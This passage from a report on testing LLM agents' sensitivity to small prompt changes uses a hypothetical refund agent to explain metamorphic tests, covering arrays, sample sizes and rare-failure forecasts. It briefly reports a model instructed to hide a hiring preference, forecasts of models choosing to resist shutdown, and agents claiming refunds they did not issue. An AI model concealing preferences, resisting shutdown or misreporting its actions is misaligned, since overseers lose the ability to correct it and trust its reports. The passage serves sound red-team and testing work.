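An attribute missing from the search's list may also have as large an effect as one on it. The researchers retested nine hiring attributes on about 1,336 résumés with three new sets of edits. Stating a willingness to relocate, which was not on the list, raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Changing the applicant's gender to female, which was on the list, raised it by 0.2 to 2.0 points.

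The LLM judges that decide which attributes stay in the search make mistakes. On 100 responses labelled by two of the researchers, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether the model had cited an attribute as a reason 84% of the time. It tended to mistake a passing mention for a reason, which removes real influences from the results. The judge that checked the edits came within one point of a human rating in 80% of 75 pairs.

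As a positive control, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct Gemma 3 27B to favour applicants with a certain attribute. In 40 tests they also instructed it to hide this preference, and in another 40 to state it. The program found 34 of the hidden preferences and correctly left out all 40 of the stated ones. But the hidden preferences were much easier to find than a shift of three points would be, because the model was instructed to always approve one version and always reject the other.

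The size of the effects may also differ in real use, because the loan and university applications were synthetic. The researchers generated them from public datasets, and some combined unlikely details. In one, a janitor earning $156,564 requested a $115,486 motorcycle loan. Such applications may leave a model unsure more often than ordinary ones do. The shift might therefore be smaller than 3.7 points for a lender with mostly clear-cut cases and larger for a lender with many borderline applicants.

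## How a red team can search a whole deployment

The search for hidden influences on loans varied only one part of the prompt, the application. A deployed agent also reads policies, records and replies from other software, and it can act on what it reads. A hypothetical online shop that receives a million refund requests a year illustrates how a red team could search all of these inputs. The shop's agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then issues a refund, refuses it or hands the request to an employee. The shop's policy allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

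### Inputs and costly actions

The team starts by saving complete prompts as the model receives them, since there may be no single department that has seen the whole text. It then lists every input and who writes it.

| Input | Who writes it | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's engineers | New lines, reordered rules |
| Refund policy | The legal department | New versions, different layout |
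| Customer's message | The customer | Typos, tone, order of events |
| Order record | The shop's database | Order of items, date format, missing fields |
| Product description | Outside sellers | Length, wording |
| Summary of earlier contacts | Another language model | A new paraphrase each time |
| Payment replies | The payment company's software | Status words, error messages |

Bogavelli and colleagues separated the variation that users can cause from variation in the prompt template. This division also shows who can fix a problem. The shop's engineers can restore the old order of the policy rules, but they can't stop customers from making typos.

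Next, the team lists the wrong actions the agent could take and what each costs the shop.

| Wrong action | Cost | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund that the policy doesn't allow | $80 | Rarely |
| Second refund for the same order | $80 | Rarely |
| Refusal of a valid refund | $40 | If the customer complains |
| Needless handover to an employee | $5 | Yes |

The team can use these costs to decide where to look hardest. A variant that causes ten needless handovers does less damage than one that causes a single second refund. Wrong refusals deserve more attention than their $40 cost alone would justify, because the customer loses money too, and the shop finds out only if the customer complains.

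### Rules for which changes should matter

For most requests, nobody has written down the correct action. Software testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of telling whether an output is right. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits a partial solution to the computer scientist Chen. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, compares the outputs for related inputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write its rules in this form:

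R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are two versions of an input, and f gives the system's output. If the inputs have the relation R_in, the outputs must have the relation R_out. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a statement did not follow from a text, then answered that it did follow from a paraphrase of the text. A tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

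For the refund agent, some rules require the action to stay the same:

- Typos in the customer's message must not change the action.
- The order in which the record lists the items must not change it.
- The status words "completed" and "accepted", which both mean that the payment company has taken on the refund, must lead to the same next step.

Others require a particular change:

- Moving the delivery date from 20 days ago to 40 days ago must turn a refund into a refusal.
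- Raising the item's price from $60 to $75 must raise the refund by $15.
- Adding an earlier refund for the same item must stop the agent from issuing another.

CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, used both types of rule and called them invariance tests and directional expectation tests. A team that wrote only invariance rules would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every request. Rules that require a change serve as positive controls and can also reveal serious faults. Cho and colleagues found their highest failure rate, 80%, on one such rule, which required the model to reverse a one-way relation when the two names in it swapped places.

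In *LLMORPH* (2026), Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules from earlier research and implemented 36 of them in a tool that others can download and extend. They ran about 561,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, 18% of the tests broke a rule. The researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults. If that share held across all the violations, about 11% of the tests found a real fault and 7% raised a false alarm.

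A metamorphic test also misses any fault that affects both versions equally. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund with and without typos, the pair passes. Cho and colleagues found more faults overall by comparing outputs with human labels than by using metamorphic tests, although the metamorphic tests caught some that the labels missed. The shop still needs a sample of requests for which an employee has determined the correct action.

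### Which combinations to try

Suppose the team chooses ten factors, such as the date format and the order of the items, and gives each one three values. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, and the team would have to run each one on many refund requests. The table compares options that need fewer runs.

| Strategy | Combinations to run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 59,049 | Everything on the list |
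| One factor at a time | 21 | Every value, with the other factors at their usual setting |
| Every pair | 14 | Every pair of values at least once |
| Random | 14 | About 81% of the pairs |
| Random | About 77 | Every pair, with 95% probability |

Changing one factor at a time makes results easy to interpret, because only one thing differs from the usual prompt. But this method cannot find two changes that are each harmless alone but cause a failure together, like the pairs of brevity instructions in the Claude Code case.

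A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of a chosen number of factors' values occurs at least once. Östergård and Stevens (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, study the smallest possible sets. For every pair among ten factors with three values, the minimum is 14. A smaller case shows how so few tests can be enough. Four factors with three values have 81 combinations, but these nine tests include every pair:

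| Test | Message | Items listed | Date | Policy layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Newest first | 4 March | Paragraphs |
| 2 | Plain | Oldest first | March 4 | Table |
| 3 | Plain | By price | 2026-03-04 | Bullets |
| 4 | Typos | Newest first | March 4 | Bullets |
| 5 | Typos | Oldest first | 2026-03-04 | Paragraphs |
| 6 | Typos | By price | 4 March | Table |
| 7 | Emotional | Newest first | 2026-03-04 | Table |
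| 8 | Emotional | Oldest first | 4 March | Bullets |
| 9 | Emotional | By price | March 4 | Paragraphs |

Each test covers six pairs, and no pair occurs twice. Test 6 combines a message that has typos with a policy written as a table, so it can reveal a failure that happens only when both are present.

The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, reports that in a NASA database application, tests of single values would have exposed 67% of the failures, tests of all pairs 93%, and tests of all triples 98%. In other programs, testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of the faults or more. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n for n factors with v values each, tested in combinations of t factors. With three values per factor, going from pairs to triples roughly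 triples the number of tests. Random tests also become less efficient for triples. Covering every triple among ten factors with four values each took Kuhn and colleagues 151 planned tests, compared with more than 900 random ones.

The team has to exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a missing delivery date in a particular date format. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS, which NIST provides for free.

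These methods need adjusting for a language model. A conventional program usually fails every time it meets the faulty combination, so one run is enough. But suppose two factors together make the refund agent fail only 5% of the time. The team would then need 59 runs of a combination that includes both factors for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running all 14 combinations that many times would take 826 runs, which is still far fewer than 59,049.

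Covering arrays are also an efficient way to estimate the effects of single factors. If the team divides 1,400 runs among the 14 combinations, about a third of the runs, or 470, include any given value. Dividing the same 1,400 runs among 21 one-at-a-time combinations gives each changed value only about 67. But two factors may often change together in such a small set of combinations, so the team has to confirm a suspected cause by changing that factor alone.

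### Letting a model propose the variants

A covering array can only combine factors that someone has thought of. In an adaptive search, a language model reads the results so far and proposes new variants. If listing items oldest first caused errors, for example, the model might propose splitting one order into two records. The team then keeps the variants that cause the most errors and asks for more like them.

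A team running this kind of search can easily mistake noise for a real effect. Suppose the agent handles a certain request correctly 95% of the time, regardless of wording. If the team tries 20 wordings once each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail, and a search for the worst wording will select it. The team has to test each selected wording again on fresh requests and use only the new results to estimate the error rate.

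Results on worst-case prompts need the same caution. Sadrieh cites a 2024 result from RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark of reworded requests created by Cao and colleagues. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower on the worst prompts than on the best, and its worst score was 9.4%. That model dates from 2023, and the lowest score tends to fall as researchers try more wordings. The worst score shows how badly a model can do, but the shop also needs to know how often customers would use those wordings.

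Efficient multi-prompt evaluation estimates the whole range of results instead. With 100 wordings and 1,000 requests, testing every combination takes 100,000 runs. The team could run a random 5% of them, fit a statistical model that gives each wording and each request its own difficulty, and use it to estimate the rest. This works well for averages, but it can hide failures that depend on a particular combination of wording and request. For example, if wording A fails only for the first of two customers and wording B fails only for the second, both score 50%, even though the choice of wording decides each customer's result. Sadrieh found this kind of interaction to be common, so the team would need to check the estimates on individual cases.

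A red team could save even more compute by having a model predict which rewordings will fail and running only those. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 11,469 trivia and research questions, each with nine rewordings. Two small models predicted whether they could answer each version, and were right about half the time or less. A trained classifier reached 66% on the trivia questions, where always predicting failure would have scored about 55%. On the harder questions, always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time and beaten every method. Newer models may predict better, but for now running the variants gives far more reliable results.

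Automated tools have reportedly produced useful numbers of findings, though their counts are not comparable. The program by Arcuschin and colleagues cost $97 per finding, or more if versions of the same influence count only once. It proposed all its attributes at the start and used early results only to decide which ones to keep testing. Choosing the right model to generate variants can also save money. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small samples to predict whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the more extreme case on the same budget. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. They also warn that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others.

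### Running the pairs

Before testing any variant, the team measures sampling noise by sending 1,000 past refund requests to the agent twice, with nothing changed. The agent's action differs between the two runs for 20 of the requests. This step is still necessary at temperature zero. Bogavelli and colleagues used temperature zero and a fixed random seed wherever the models allowed it, and still found differences between responses to identical prompts.

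The team then lists the items in each order record from oldest to newest, and the action changes in 60 of the 1,000 requests. Employees need to decide the correct action for only those 60, because a request that gets the same action under both versions can't add or remove an error. They should not know which version produced which action. The new order turns a correct action into a wrong one in 45 requests and does the opposite in 15, so the error rate rises by three percentage points. A paired test, like the one in the search for hidden influences on loans, gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

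The team runs the agent on a test copy of the payment system, which avoids paying out real money, and grades the actions recorded in that system's log. Comparing the text of the replies could miss the most expensive errors, since "I have refunded $20" and "I have refunded $200" are nearly the same sentence. An agent can also write that it has issued a refund when it has not. Cho and colleagues used a text-similarity score for free-text answers, counting two answers as equivalent above 0.8. This is a reasonable shortcut for paraphrased sentences, but a refund needs an exact comparison of order, amount and recipient.

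Someone also has to check that the variants kept their meaning. In an example from Razavi and colleagues, a model rewrote "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" to ask for a "geographical location". The tested model answered "Sudan's confluence", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. The new question no longer asked for a city, so the answer was vague but not clearly a failure. A similar mistake in a refund request would be changing "arrived on 4 March" to "arrived in early March". Software can check that dates, amounts and order numbers are unchanged, and people can read the pairs in which the action flipped. They should also read a sample of the other pairs, because an accidental change to a fact may have hidden a real effect.

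### How many requests a test needs

Suppose the agent handles 80% of difficult requests correctly and the team wants to detect a drop to 77%. If the team uses different requests for the old and new prompts, the number needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, n is about 2,900, so the whole test takes about 5,900 runs.

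Testing both versions on the same requests usually takes far fewer requests. The share of pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails then replaces the expression in square brackets, because that share is the variation that matters.

| Share of pairs that flip | Pairs needed to detect a three-point drop |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 435 |
| 10% | About 870 |
| 20% | About 1,740 |

Testing 20 changes at once with a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which nearly doubles the number of pairs needed. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many pairs. If 10% of pairs flip, detecting a one-point drop takes about 7,850 pairs.

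These formulas assume independent requests. Running 50 requests 20 times each gives 1,000 results but samples only 50 customers' problems. Repeated runs measure noise well, but the red team needs new requests to learn how the agent handles the variety of real cases.

### Ranking the findings by expected loss

The team can now rank its findings by the number of exposed cases, the added error rate and the cost of an error. Suppose its tests produced these three:

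| Finding | Requests affected per year | Added error rate | Cost per error | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accepted" instead of "completed" leads to a second refund | 5,000 | 30% | $80 | $120,000 |
| Items listed oldest first | 50,000 | 3% | $60 | $90,000 |
| Typos in the message | 300,000 | 0.1% | $40 | $12,000 |

The most expensive finding affects only one request in 200. It also comes from the payment company's software, so tests that changed only customers' messages would have missed it.

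The ranking is less certain than it looks. Suppose the figure for typos came from 1,000 pairs, in which 16 answers changed from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval would then be an added error rate of about 1.2%. Across 300,000 requests, that rate would cost $143,000 a year and put typos at the top of the list. A common variation therefore needs a larger test than a rare one, even if its measured effect is small.

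The three findings together cost $222,000 a year. If the agent also makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of all requests, at an average of $50 each, those cost another $1 million. In this shop, sensitivity to small changes is worth fixing but isn't the largest risk. It could be the largest in a different shop, for example if the payment company used the word "accepted" in every reply.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

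Suppose the team runs 1,000 independent tests with the word "completed" and never sees a second refund. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. At $80 each, those failures would cost $240,000. To lower the limit to ten in a million, the team would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

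Jones and colleagues tried to extract more information from a small test. Instead of recording only whether a failure occurred, they measured the probability of failure for each input, p. A request might have a 1% chance of triggering a second refund even though the agent handled it correctly in the first run. They then looked at how quickly this probability grows among the most dangerous inputs, using the score:

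ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above ψ often falls in a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to inputs rarer than any they have seen.

For a simplified example, suppose one refund request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of triggering a second refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Going from the first group to the second multiplies −log p by two thirds. If the line continues, every further tenfold step does the same:

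| How rare the request is | Chance of a second refund | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| One in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| One in 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

A red team that tested 1,000 requests would predict that the riskiest request in a million has about a one-in-four chance of causing a second refund.

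In an experiment on varied instructions, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions in which one answer was undesirable, such as resisting a shutdown. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of the undesirable answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the results. When no prompt in the sample made the undesirable answer more likely than the other, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

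They also forecast what share of system prompts would make the model choose the undesirable answer when no prompt in the small test had done so. The new method was typically off by a factor of about 11, and the log-normal method by a factor of more than 10,000. An estimate that is off by a factor of 11 can help a company decide whether a problem is likely to appear in use, but it is too rough for a budget.

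The method assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as those in actual use. This fails if customers change their habits or the payment company changes its software. The method also assumes that the small test reaches far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. If only the word "accepted" causes second refunds, and no tested request contains it, the results will show no trace of the problem. With only ten points in the fit, a few unusual requests can change the forecast considerably.

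Measuring p also takes many runs unless the model reports probabilities. A request with a 0.1% chance of failure will usually show no failure in 100 runs, so the team would need thousands of runs per request. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. For $80 refunds, the shop mainly needs the average failure rate, since its total loss depends on the sum of all the probabilities. Forecasting the riskiest request is more useful for an action that must never happen, such as deleting every customer's records.

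### What to do with the findings

The most reliable way to protect a critical action is to enforce a fixed rule in ordinary software. For example, the payment system can reject a second refund for the same item whatever the model requests, which would prevent the $120,000 loss caused by the word "accepted". The same rule written in the system prompt would be weaker, like the anti-bias instructions in the hiring tests.

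Fixed rules cost little when exceptions are rare. A strict 30-day limit would cost more, because the shop might want to accept later returns of faulty items. If 1% of requests are valid exceptions, employees would handle 10,000 more requests a year, at a cost of $50,000. The rule must also take the delivery date from the database, because if the model supplies the date, a misread message can still get past the check.

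Human review suits requests close to a threshold, such as returns 29 or 31 days after delivery, and requests for which two runs of the agent disagree. In the study of medical image models, withholding uncertain answers cut the share of wrong answers by more than half. But reviewing 5% of the shop's requests at $5 each would cost $250,000, more than the three findings cost combined. That would be worth the money only if reviewers also caught many ordinary mistakes, and they would still miss errors that the agent makes consistently and confidently.

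Retesting costs much less. At a hypothetical five cents a run, 7,850 pairs of runs would cost about $785. A one-percentage-point increase in errors across a million requests would cost the shop $500,000 a year, so even a large test is a good investment. The shop should run it after every change to the prompt, the model or the software that supplies text to the agent. It should also test on a regular schedule, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's shopping choices changed while its name stayed the same. Each test should include some new requests. If engineers keep adjusting the prompt until it passes the same 1,000 cases, the score will eventually be a poor measure of how the agent handles other requests.

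A company that trains its own model can also try to make it less sensitive to phrasing. Sadrieh's thesis tests a method called Prompt-TIES. For each training example, the method calculates how each phrasing would change the model's parameters and discards the smallest 20% of these changes. Then, for each parameter, it finds whether the increases or the decreases have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three phrasings would change a parameter by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6. A plain average gives a change of about +0.07. In Prompt-TIES, the increases total 0.8 and the decrease is 0.6, so the method averages only the two increases, for a change of +0.4.

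This method and a variant produced the large drop in variation per example mentioned earlier, in two models of up to about one billion parameters. The advantage disappeared in two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that uses less computing power and adjusts a small set of added parameters. Sadrieh thinks LoRA updates for different phrasings are harder to combine one parameter at a time. The method also must store a separate set of changes for each phrasing, so storing the changes for five phrasings takes five times as much memory as for one.

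Greater stability did not always mean better answers. In one of six difficult examples that Sadrieh examined, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same wrong answer under every phrasing. Mixing several phrasings into the training data raised average scores in all four models, but it did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. Across all the training methods, the gap between scores on the best and worst phrasings was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score. Most of the tasks had short answers, and none of the variations involved typos, so the results may not apply to an agent that reads customers' messages and issues refunds. A shop that rents a commercial model usually cannot change its training in this way, and would benefit more from a check in its payment system.
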